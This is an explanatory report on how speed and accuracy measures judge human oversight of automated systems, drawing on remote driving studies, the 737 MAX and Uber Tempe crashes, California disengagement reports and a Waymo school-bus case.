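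Trautmannsheimer and colleagues recommend monitoring remote drivers' heart rates to detect overload before their driving deteriorates. But their results table shows both a higher heart rate and a longer interval between heartbeats with the longer delay. These results contradict each other, because a higher heart rate means shorter intervals.

They also describe an earlier experiment by Neumeier and colleagues, who added 0, 150 or 300 milliseconds of delay. Drivers did not perform significantly worse with 150 milliseconds. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025) treats that delay as moderate and typical of 4G and 5G networks. With 300 milliseconds, drivers did clearly worse in complex tasks such as steering between pylons, but they could often tolerate the delay in simple or slow manoeuvres.

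Trautmannsheimer and colleagues describe another experiment, in which people controlling ground robots took longer to finish when the delay was longer but did not drive significantly worse. The operators may have kept their accuracy by slowing down, which would fit the speed-accuracy trade-off.

Operators may not realise that network delay is affecting their driving. In *Operating in the Unknown*, a simulator study, people who had not been told about changes in delay adapted their driving as much as people who had. The uninformed group attributed any difference they felt to their own alertness, the mechanical controls or practice. An employer who didn't record the delay could just as easily blame the operator for its effects.

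Delay matters much less when operators only give advice because, as with Waymo's overseas staff, it is short compared with the time they spend deciding. Colley and colleagues chose to study advice partly because earlier researchers considered it unsafe to expect a remote driver to take over a fast vehicle within seconds. Those researchers thought remote takeovers were better suited to vehicles that had already pulled over or were travelling below 10 miles per hour.

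### What an operator-to-vehicle ratio leaves out

The number of vehicles one operator can handle depends on the job. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, found that experienced operators could monitor the condition of up to 15 drones with moderate automation, but could control the missions and equipment of only three.

Supervision can be slow even when the ratio is low. At the start of that project, one operator monitored five drones by checking 13 health readings per drone against a paper checklist. The researchers report that the cycle for supervising one drone took five minutes, so a fault that began just after a check could go unnoticed for minutes.

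Fan-out also does not directly measure decision quality. If the operator with 120 seconds of neglect time cuts the interaction time from 20 to 10 seconds by guessing, fan-out rises from 7 to 13. Wrong answers would reduce neglect time, and therefore fan-out, if the vehicles soon needed help again, but not if they sent a vehicle into danger without prompting another request for help. Crandall and Cummings accept that shorter interactions are not always better and propose also measuring how well the robot performs during and after each one.

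The ratio of vehicles to operators also doesn't show how long vehicles wait. In the earlier queueing example, one operator supervised four vehicles, and each waited 11 seconds on average. If ten operators shared 40 such vehicles, the ratio would be the same, but the average wait would be only 0.2 seconds because an operator would nearly always be free.

Sharing works this well only if the vehicles need help at unrelated times. A power cut that turned off a city's traffic lights could make all 40 request help at once. Ten operators who took 20 seconds per request would then have four requests each, and the last vehicles would wait a minute, as long as if each operator had been assigned four vehicles. With one operator for every 43 cars, roughly the ratio Waymo reported, and the same 20 seconds per request, the last car would wait 14 minutes if all 43 requested help at once.

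Porat and colleagues came to treat the ratio of operators to vehicles as a result of how the work is organised, not a target. Their teams of operators generally did better than one person controlling the same number of vehicles. A single operator did better when the tasks were similar or the areas of interest overlapped, because team members had to spend time coordinating.

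## Accident investigations and records from vehicles in service

Unlike experimenters, accident investigators have to work out afterwards when a fault began, using flight recorders, cameras and vehicle logs. Companies also time their operators during ordinary work, but each chooses what to time and how much to publish.

### The response time Boeing assumed for the 737 MAX

Crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners killed all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on March 10, 2019. In both cases, a faulty sensor activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

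Boeing had added MCAS because the model's larger engines pushed the nose up in some conditions. Pilots could undo its effect with trim switches on the control wheel, which move the same stabiliser. But if the sensor still showed the nose too high, MCAS started again five seconds later. To stop it permanently, the crew had to move two cutout switches between the seats. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals with the FAA's approval.

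Before certification, Boeing classified an unintended activation as a "major" failure, partly because it decided that pilots could react within 4 seconds, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. Certain failures that take pilots at least 10 seconds to counter are classified as "catastrophic". Under the FAA's guidance, a major failure should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion. A difference of a few seconds in the assumed response time could therefore change the required reliability by a factor of 10,000.

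Boeing had evidence that some pilots might take longer. An email from November 2012 shows that a company test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator and considered the result "catastrophic". A second employee, who had reacted faster in another session, replied that the question needed more analysis. Boeing never gave the FAA this result, and no specific rule required it to. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, lists faulty assumptions about pilot response times among the causes of the crashes.

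One slow run shows that a slow response was possible, even from a professional test pilot, but not that most pilots would need 10 seconds. A few faster runs could not rule out that possibility. If one pilot in 20 would take more than 10 seconds, ten tests would still have a 60 percent chance of including no such response.

Boeing later made MCAS more powerful and allowed it to act in more flight conditions. Aviation Week reports that Boeing did not repeat its safety assessments for the new version. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) says that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after a change in March 2016 and left its classification unchanged. The two accounts may refer to different steps, since a simulator session is only part of a full assessment.

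### The alerts missing from Boeing's tests

Boeing tested the hazard by making the simulator's stabiliser move as MCAS would move it. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the control column getting heavier. Boeing wanted to study how pilots responded to the movement whatever its cause, so it did not simulate the faulty sensor that might trigger it.

On the accident flights, the same sensor fault also set off a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It began at about the time of take-off, before MCAS first moved the stabiliser. Other alerts indicated that the captain's and first officer's instruments showed different airspeeds and altitudes. The accident crews therefore had several apparent problems to sort out, some with their own checklists, whereas the test pilots had one. Surprise may also have added to the delay, since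 it made airline pilots less likely to follow the stall procedure in simulators.

The flight recorder data from the Ethiopian aircraft show how much the crew's latency depends on which response is timed. The first MCAS movement lasted 9 seconds. The captain used the trim switches to undo part of it about 3 seconds after it ended, or about 12 seconds after it began. The crew moved the cutout switches only after a second MCAS movement, more than 17 seconds after the first one began.

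Moving the cutout switches was the correct response, but by then the stabiliser was so far out of position that the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. Air loads also made the trim wheel hard to turn by hand. The crew apparently switched the electric trim back on to raise the nose, and five seconds after they made two brief inputs, MCAS pushed it down again. An analyst who scored only whether the crew moved the cutout switches would have counted this as a correct response.

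On the Lion Air flight, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each movement with the trim switches, though only partly for the last few. They never stopped the cause, and the same problem returned a few seconds after each response. An analyst who treated each movement as a separate fault would still count a long run of successful responses.

On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same sensor fault. After several MCAS movements, the captain noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself and used the cutout switches to stop it. When he moved them back, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut the system out again. The crew worked through three checklists, trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely. The NTSB includes this flight among the three on which pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed,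 so a crew could depart from that assumption and still respond well enough to land safely.

### What regulators changed after the crashes

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019, none of which replaced Boeing's assumed 4-second response time with another number. In two of them, it asked the FAA to make Boeing and other manufacturers consider every alert that a failure could set off, and allow for pilots who don't respond as assumed. In another, it asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem. The other four were about better methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and displays that show which action is most urgent.

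This approach makes sense because no single number would suit every failure. A pilot might need 3 seconds to recognise a moving trim wheel in a quiet cockpit and 30 seconds with the stick shaker running. The need for better methods was also well known. The NTSB quotes a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry that found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

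An FAA office began reviewing MCAS in January 2019, between the two crashes. According to the House committee, the office's draft found that Boeing had met all certification requirements but implied that Boeing's and the FAA's assumptions about reaction time were faulty. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed, and the agency never completed it.

The FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020 with redesigned software and new training. MCAS now compares readings from two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and leaves pilots able to overcome it with the control column. These changes make it less important for pilots to respond quickly, which is safer than relying on a more accurate estimate of their speed.

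In December 2020, the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which called for risk calculations to use realistic assumptions about pilots' response times. The FAA revised its general rules on system safety assessments in 2024, mainly to deal with faults that stay hidden until something else fails. Manufacturers still have to decide which pilots to test, how much to tell them beforehand and how many alerts to include, and these choices can easily change a measured response time by several seconds.

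### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an automated test car belonging to Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was alone in the car. The NTSB's final report, published in 2019, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera that faced the driver:

| Time | What the software did | What the driver did |
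|---|---|---|
| About 6 s before impact | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 s before | Detected Herzberg by radar and classed her as a vehicle | Looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s before | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looked down |
| 1.2 s before | Recognised a dangerous situation and began a one-second pause | Looked down |
| About 1 s before | Continued the pause | Looked back at the road |
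| 0.2 s before | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car | Looked at the road |
| 0.02 s before | Gave up control | Turned the steering wheel |
| 0.7 s after | – | Braked |

The software detected Herzberg early but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it calculated her path without using her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would walk in front of the car. Uber had added the one-second pause to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms.

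The driver responded 0.18 seconds after the alert, about 1 second after looking up, and almost 5.6 seconds after the software first detected Herzberg. People can hardly press a button within 0.18 seconds of hearing a tone, so the driver was almost certainly reacting to seeing her, not to the alert. Measuring takeover time from the alert would nevertheless make the response look exceptionally fast.

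These figures don't show how the driver had been monitoring the road before the last few seconds. The driver had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and the NTSB found that the driver had been distracted by a personal phone throughout. It named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's inadequate oversight of its drivers, among other factors. Uber could check drivers' attention on video but rarely did, and it had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier.

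A driver who often looks down can still have short takeover times, because an alert draws attention back to the road. In the Tempe crash, the software gave no alert until a collision was unavoidable, so the outcome depended on whether the driver was already watching the road.

A driver would also have had less than 5.6 seconds to respond, because radar can detect someone in the dark before a driver can. At 44 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 57 metres to stop, a distance the car covers in 2.9 seconds without braking. The driver in Tempe looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

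Uber could have measured monitoring directly from its video, for instance by recording how often and how long drivers looked away. This would have identified the problem in Tempe, but not the drivers on the Swedish test track who watched an obstacle and still hit it.

### Reaction times in California's test reports

California provides a much larger set of response times. For about a decade, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing automated cars to report disengagements, occasions when the software or the test driver ended automated driving. Some early reports included a reaction time, measured from when the car alerted the driver to a technology failure until the driver took manual control.

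Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the first reports, which covered 460,097 miles of automated driving between September 2014 and November 2015. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact reaction times. Other companies that reported them wrote entries such as "< 1 sec", which cannot be averaged.

Google's drivers took an average of 0.83 seconds to respond in 165 system failures, and Mercedes-Benz's took 0.84 seconds in 487. But the standard deviation was 0.53 seconds for Google and 0.90 for Mercedes-Benz, so Mercedes-Benz probably had more very slow responses. If both sets of times follow a log-normal distribution, about 0.6 percent of Google's times and 3 percent of Mercedes-Benz's were longer than 3 seconds.

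*"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi, 2019) extended this kind of analysis to tests carried out up to 2017. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They calculated an overall mean of 1.14 seconds from the same data.

A simple average of four means in this range would be at least 1.40 seconds, so that overall mean of 1.14 seconds must give more weight to manufacturers with more cases. The slowest manufacturer can then have supplied at most 14 percent of the cases. Because the overall mean mostly describes the faster manufacturers, a company could not use it to predict how its own drivers would perform.

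In *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), the test drivers' average reaction time from the California reports falls between the average brake reaction times of motorcyclists (0.60 seconds) and car drivers (1.13 seconds). The comparison favors the test drivers, because an alert told them something was wrong, whereas a driver on the road usually has to notice a hazard first. Dixit and colleagues point out that the DMV's definition of reaction time leaves out this perception time.

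The test drivers were also unusual in that they had formal training and their employers told them to stay alert and to take control whenever they felt it necessary. On urban streets, the most common reaction time was about 0.37 seconds. A driver could hardly find the wheel, understand the traffic and choose a manoeuvre in that time, so many probably had their hands on or near the wheel already. The car counted as under manual control once they took over, whether or not they had decided what to do next.

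Dixit and colleagues found that drivers reacted more slowly as the cars covered more miles, and suggest that drivers had come to trust the technology. This is plausible, and would mean that better software can make the people supervising it react more slowly. But the cars, roads and causes of failure may also have changed over the same period. We cannot separate these explanations using the reports, because drivers were not tested on the same failure at different levels of experience.

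### What the disengagement reports left out

The DMV defines reaction time as starting at an alert, so these times cover only failures that the car detected. They don't measure how quickly drivers noticed failures that the car missed.

Suppose a car alerts its driver to 50 failures and makes 10 other errors without an alert. The driver responds to every alert in 0.8 seconds, catches eight of the other errors and misses two. The company reports 58 disengagements and a mean reaction time of 0.8 seconds. The two missed errors go unrecorded unless they cause a crash, although they are the best evidence that the driver's supervision was inadequate.

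A driver may intervene and still not act in time. In three of the 12 accidents that Dixit and colleagues list, the driver switched to manual control moments before the collision. The automated car was at fault in only one of the 12, so these may have been good attempts to avoid another driver's mistake. Counting disengagements would not separate these takeovers from ones that prevented a crash.

Companies also had different rules for what to report. Google reported a manual disengagement only if safe operation had required the driver to take over. It checked these cases in a simulator and found that 13 of the 69 would have ended in a collision if the driver had not taken over. This is a rough measure of whether the driver was right to intervene, and most disengagement figures don't include one. However, it covers only cases that Google had already judged important.

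*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that some manufacturers left out manual disengagements they considered unnecessary. This removes one of the four outcomes of supervision from the data, the one in which the driver wrongly stops a correct action. A driver who intervened at the slightest doubt would then appear to have perfect judgement.

These differences make the companies' rates almost impossible to compare. In the first reports, Google reported about 1.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles and Mercedes-Benz reported 980. Mercedes-Benz's cars probably needed more help, but part of the gap may come from reporting rules. A company could also lower its rate by telling drivers to intervene less, without changing the software.

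Dixit and colleagues treat the number of manual disengagements as a sign of how much drivers trusted the car. In months with more automatic disengagements per mile, drivers also chose to take over more often (correlation 0.73). Drivers may have lost trust after seeing the car fail. They may also have intervened more because the car was driving badly or the roads were difficult, in which case they were responding well to worse conditions.

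The reports no longer included reaction times after 2017, according to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*. The earlier records were also incomplete. *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California*, a data set covering 2014 to 2019, includes individual disengagements from only some companies and reaction times in only some cases.

California has now replaced the reports under new rules, which the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced on April 28. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies had over-reported routine events with no bearing on safety. Test operators must now report system failures in which the driver takes over the driving task, but they can leave out precautionary interventions.

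The new rule should make the reports more relevant to safety, but if the system fails and the driver does nothing, the condition for this type of report is still not met. The DMV's proposals also included notices that police issue when an automated vehicle breaks a traffic law, which could reveal some errors that a driver missed. But police see only a small share of driving, so these notices can't be used to count all the errors drivers miss.

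### What remote assistance companies disclose

Driverless services have no safety driver, and the California DMV did not require disengagement reports from companies operating under its deployment permits. The inquiry Senator Markey opened in February 2026 was therefore a rare chance to learn how often people help these vehicles and how well they do it, but all seven companies he wrote to refused to say how often their remote operators intervene.

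Most of them did provide figures for network latency, either in their letters or in later correspondence with Markey's staff. The table combines those figures, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports them, with what the companies said about measuring their operators' work:

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst delay | How it assesses operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | Session records and live observation |
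| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Not stated | Correctness and handling time |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not stated | Monitoring, with no measures named |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Not stated | Completed requests and time to connect and resolve them |
| Zoox | Not stated | 333 ms | Tests, audits and live supervision |
| Tesla | Not stated | Not stated | Random audits of whether the operator acted correctly |
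| Aurora | Not stated | Not stated | Efficiency and performance, with no measures named |

The last column shows that several companies record how long their operators take or whether they are right. None gave Markey the results. Motional's measure is the closest to what he asked for because it includes both the time to connect an operator and the time to resolve the request, but Motional published only the network delay.

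The senator's report treats the range of delays as a serious safety risk and cites a study in which a delay of 300 milliseconds made remote driving dangerous. But remote advisers don't steer, and the report acknowledges that no research has established how long a delay would be dangerous for their work. A long delay could still mislead an adviser if the scene changed quickly.

The companies gave different reasons for withholding their intervention rates. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and said the raw number of requests was not material to how well its software performs. May Mobility said that companies count interventions differently, so a comparison could mislead. The California reports show that this objection is fair, but the companies could have published their definitions along with the numbers.

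Waymo's staffing figures at least set an upper limit on how much help its cars receive. In February 2026, Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week with about 70 agents on duty at any time. That amounts to 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 106 seconds per ride. The average time agents spend on requests per ride must be lower, since they also wait between requests and some of them deal with crashes or the police. This limit is too loose to distinguish a typical ride that needs one second of help from one that needs a minute.

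Software changes also make handling times hard to compare from year to year. According to Motional's letter to Markey, about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 percent now. The software now handles most of these cases, so operators receive a different mix of requests. Operators could become faster at every type of request and still have a longer average time if the remaining types are harder.

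Errors may also depend on how long an operator has been working. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks, Tesla's spend about 7.5 hours at their desks, and May Mobility's take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Laboratory research on monitoring gives some reason to expect more errors later in a long shift. The companies log their operators' sessions, so they presumably have the data to check this, but none reported error rates by hour.

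### A wrong answer about a school bus

In Austin on January 12, 2026, a remote agent gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus's signals. The case shows that network latency is a poor measure of an operator's judgement. The bus had stopped to pick up students at about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather. The Waymo car, empty and coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for it.

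Three other cars passed the bus while the Waymo car waited. A fourth passed after the Waymo car had sent its question and before the agent replied "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus too, followed by the car behind it. NTSB counted six vehicles that passed the bus illegally, five of them with human drivers.

Outdated information from a slow connection is unlikely to explain the agent's error, although the senator's report raised that possibility. The agent worked at one of Waymo's US centres, where the network delay is usually a small fraction of a second. The bus was displaying its signals before the car sent the question, and its stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so even a picture several seconds old should have shown the same thing.

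The location also makes Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines an unlikely cause, although the report discusses the two issues together. It is more plausible that the video was unclear, that the agent misunderstood what "active signals" meant, or that seeing other cars pass the bus made the agent think its signals were off. The NTSB has not published what the agent saw or how long the agent took to answer, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether haste contributed.

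If the agent had answered in two seconds, a supervisor who looked only at handling time would have seen an efficient response. Waymo also measures correctness, but it checks only a sample of events, and a reviewer must know the right answer to mark a response as wrong. In this case, the bus had cameras that recorded passing vehicles, and the Austin school district was already reporting such incidents. If a similar error happened beside a vehicle without cameras, the session could easily remain in the records as successful.

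Waymo and the other companies told Markey that their vehicles can reject unsafe advice. His report says the Austin case casts doubt on this. Vehicles can probably reject some kinds of unsafe advice more reliably than others. If an agent suggests a path through a parked car, the vehicle can compare the path with what its sensors detect. But the car in Austin asked about the signals because it needed help interpreting them, so it had much less basis for rejecting the answer.

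Withholding intervention rates makes the error harder to interpret, because a single case can't show how often agents answer wrongly. If they wrongly answer one in 100 questions about school buses, Waymo should probably stop relying on their answers alone. If they wrongly answer one in 100,000, improving the software's own recognition of buses might prevent more violations.

The NTSB's account was still preliminary in September 2026 and included no finding of probable cause. A separate investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, has progressed further. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software after similar incidents. It said it had completed the update in November, before the Austin case.

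On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The agency said most of the incidents occurred after the update. It will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the violations. To do that, it will need to separate cases where the software misjudged a bus on its own from cases where a remote agent gave it the wrong answer.

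## Using speed and accuracy scores to judge human oversight

Companies and regulators rely on human operators to reduce the harm that automated systems do. A speed or accuracy score can show that operators do this only if four conditions are met, and many scores improve even when none of them is. The automation must have made some errors during the test, and someone other than the operator must know which decisions were wrong. The operator must respond early enough to change the outcome, and the results must be better than they would have been with no operator.

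### Two operators and five faults

Suppose an automated system makes 1,000 decisions, of which five are wrong. Operator A approves every decision after 2 seconds. Operator B spends 8 seconds on each, catches four of the five wrong decisions and stops 20 correct ones.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 2 s | 8 s |
| Faults caught | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Correct actions wrongly stopped | 0 of 995 | 20 of 995 |
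| Accuracy | 99.5% | 97.9% |
| Inverse efficiency (lower is better) | 2.0 s | 8.2 s |

Operator A is faster and more accurate, and has a much better inverse efficiency score, but the outcome would have been the same without an operator. Someone who always approves the machine's decisions is exactly as accurate as the machine, and that accuracy is very high when faults are rare.

A and B differ in sensitivity. B's hit rate of 80 percent and false-alarm rate of 2.0 percent give a *d′* of 0.84 + 2.05, or about 2.9. A's rates are both zero, so A treated faults and correct actions alike and showed no ability to tell them apart.

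An analyst could still misjudge A by using the usual correction for infinite *z* values, which replaces a rate of zero with 0.5 ÷ *n*. This gives A a hit rate of 10 percent and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent. A's *d′* would then be 2.0, a respectable score, even though A never looked. The score is this high only because there were 5 faults and 995 correct actions, so the four counts need to appear beside any *d′*.

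Whether B is worth employing depends on the machine's task. For each fault caught, B works for about 33 minutes and makes five needless stops. That would not be worthwhile if the machine were sorting holiday photographs, but it probably would be if the machine were deciding whether a car may pass a school bus.

### How few real faults an operator meets

B caught four of five faults, or 80 percent, but with so few faults the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 28 to 99 percent. A caught none of five, which is compatible with a true catch rate as high as 52 percent. A supervisor could not be sure from these catch rates alone how far apart the two operators were.

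To estimate a catch rate of about 80 percent to within 5 percentage points, a researcher needs about 246 faults. The work required depends on the base rate of failure:

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Decisions needed | Review time at 8 s each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 49,200 | 109 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 246,000 | 547 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.46 million | 5,467 hours |

The last figure is about three years of full-time work for one person. In that time the software would change several times and the operator would gain experience or grow careless, so the average might not describe the operator's performance at any one time. Donmez, Pina and Cummings (2008), in *Evaluation Criteria for Human-Automation Performance Metrics*, point out that in most fields an operator can go a whole career without meeting a critical signal. An experiment that kept faults this rare would need very many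 participants, as medical studies of rare diseases do.

If fifty operators each encounter five faults, their 250 pooled results are enough to judge the oversight arrangement as a whole. But pooling can hide differences between operators. If half of them catch every fault and the other half catch none, the pooled catch rate is 50 percent, even though no operator has that rate.

Missed faults also go unrecorded, as they did in California's disengagement reports. From the logs alone, B would appear to have caught every known fault, and A would appear to have encountered none. If an auditor rechecked a random tenth of B's 976 approvals, they would have a one in ten chance of finding the missed fault.

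### Choosing what to measure

Donmez and colleagues proposed five criteria for choosing measures of supervisory control:

| Criterion | What the researcher should consider |
|---|---|
| Experimental constraints | Time, money, the stage of development, and whether the test takes place in a simulator or in the field |
| Comprehensive understanding | How directly the measure answers the main question, and whether it helps explain the other measures |
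| Construct validity | Whether the measure responds to changes in the intended quality, separates it from similar qualities and works consistently |
| Statistical efficiency | The number of measures, the number of observations and the size of the expected effect |
| Measurement technique efficiency | Whether taking the measurement disturbs the person or the task |

Inverse efficiency does well on most of these criteria. It costs almost nothing, disturbs nobody and uses 1,000 observations per operator. But it fails on construct validity, because the score improves when the operator stops looking. The catch rate measures oversight much more directly, but with only five observations its statistical efficiency is very poor. Researchers who want a valid measure therefore have to find more faults or insert some.

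Self-reports can also lack construct validity. Donmez and colleagues note that operators who rate their own situation awareness may not know what they have failed to notice. In an earlier study they cite, about half the participants based their rating on how much information they had attended to, and the other half on how much they thought they had missed.

Using more measures raises the risk of a false positive. If a researcher compares two displays on ten unrelated measures, each with a 5 percent risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 40 percent. Measures can also interfere with one another. For example, freezing a simulator to question operators reveals what they know about the situation, but it interrupts the task and may change their response times. Donmez and colleagues therefore recommend judging a set of measures together.

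In *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*, Pina, Donmez and Cummings (2008) suggest using at least one measure from each of five classes: mission success, the automation's behaviour, the operator's behaviour, the operator's mental and physical state, and how well the team works together. They also reviewed their own laboratory's experiments and found that they had regularly recorded reaction times and decision accuracy but had neglected how operators divided their attention, and that many of their measures duplicated one another. They admit that they had tended to choose popular measures that were easy to collect, and they think other researchers do the same.

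A formal method for choosing measures may not help much. Donmez and Cummings (2010), in *Metric Selection for Evaluating Human Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, asked 31 human factors practitioners to choose workload measures for a hypothetical experiment. The practitioners then used two tools that scored each measure by its weighted benefits minus its weighted costs. Most had already picked the measures the tools suggested, which is not surprising because they supplied the weights themselves. Donmez and Cummings conclude that the tools may be most useful as a reminder of what to consider.

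### Authority, knowledge and willingness

Operator A's scores don't show why A approved everything. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that people can reliably reduce risk only if they have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the job.

Operator A could have failed for any of four reasons, which would all produce the same scores but need different remedies. The stop button might not work, and an engineer would have to fix it. Two seconds might be too short to read the case, so A would need more time. A might be exhausted and need shorter shifts. Or A might have stopped caring after months without a fault, which would mean changing the job or giving it to someone else.

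Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as a threat to the first two conditions. An operator with a few seconds to react to a warning may not understand it, and one with only a split second to override a decision may not reach the button in time. They still count it as oversight when someone reflexively hits the stop button on a factory robot just before it injures a worker. A fast response can therefore be good oversight, as long as the person knows enough to make it.

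An employer can make operators less willing to intervene by requiring a report after every override. Operators may then let a doubtful decision pass because they fear they could not justify stopping it. Signal detection theory can distinguish this reluctance from a lack of skill. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using the theory to study what affects operators' sensitivity to errors and their readiness to report them. The paper applies it to unfair decisions as well as inaccurate ones, although someone must choose a standard of fairness before unfair decisions can be counted.

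Suppose B's employer introduces such a report. B's *d′* stays at 2.9, but B now stops an action only on stronger evidence and catches two faults in five. Needless stops fall from 20 to about one, and accuracy rises from 97.9 to 99.6 percent. A manager who looked only at accuracy would call the report a success, even though B catches half as many faults as before.

Signal detection theory does not account for whether operators have the authority to act on what they detect. In a laboratory, correctly pressing a key marked "fault" counts as a hit even if a real operator would have had no working control to press.

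*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) combines these requirements in a framework for judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. For monitoring, the relevant information must be available, and the operator must notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the operator needs authority, skill and willingness, as well as a practical action that addresses the risk.

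They distinguish three levels of success. At the lowest, people take over when the machine reaches its limits. At the next, people detect the machine's errors. At the highest, people and machine together do better than either would alone. B reaches the second level, but B's accuracy is 97.9 percent, below the machine's 99.5 percent. B makes five needless stops for every fault caught so, leaving aside the cost of B's time, B reduces total harm only if a missed fault is more than five times as bad as a needless stop.

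The framework also covers people who work more slowly. If all four of B's catches involved the same kind of road sign, a developer could correct the software and prevent the next hundred errors. B's score for individual decisions would not reflect that benefit. Gaube and colleagues tried a template based on the framework in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. The template can therefore expose gaps in a plan, but the researchers did not measure whether using it reduced harm.

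Operators may notice when their role gives them no meaningful choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a drone experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less causal connection to a crash than participants with a meaningful choice. These results describe feelings, not performance, but an operator who feels unconnected to the outcome has little reason to keep checking.

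### When speed becomes a target

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to aim for it. Handling time is especially vulnerable to this because an operator can always shorten it by approving without looking. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance among the incentives that undermine oversight.

Suppose B's employer sets a target of 4 seconds per decision. B meets it by reviewing a third of the decisions properly, at 8 seconds each, and approving the rest after 2 seconds:

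| | Before the target | After the target |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 8 s | 4 s |
| Accuracy | 97.9% | 99.0% |
| Inverse efficiency | 8.2 s | 4.0 s |
| Faults caught, on average | 4 of 5 | 1.3 of 5 |

The figures in the first three rows all improve while two-thirds of the protection disappears. Adding an accuracy target would not prevent that loss, because approving more decisions makes B more accurate.

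Spending the same time on every case is not ideal. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people from psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as concentrating on borderline grades or on the system's known weaknesses. Average time can't show which approach an operator chose, because someone who spends a minute on each of 20 doubtful answers and skips the rest has the same average as someone who divides the 20 minutes equally among all 82.

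Override rates can reveal some of the worst cases of poor oversight. Kovrr, a company that sells risk-management software, suggests treating a very low override rate combined with a very short review time as a sign that review has stopped working. This advice does not come from a controlled study, and it depends on how often the automated system is wrong. If one decision in 200 is wrong, the chance that 1,000 decisions contain no errors is less than 1 percent, so a record with no overrides is suspicious. If one in 10,000 is wrong, the chance is about 90 percent, and a good operator would normally override nothing.

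### Inserting test faults

An employer who can't wait for enough real faults can insert known errors among the real cases. Some airports already do this with baggage screeners. Software adds the image of a weapon to an X-ray of a real bag and notifies the screener afterwards. Inserted errors are a much cheaper way than a full second review to test whether anyone is looking. Kovrr describes them as the only direct test, which overstates the case because a second review would also show it.

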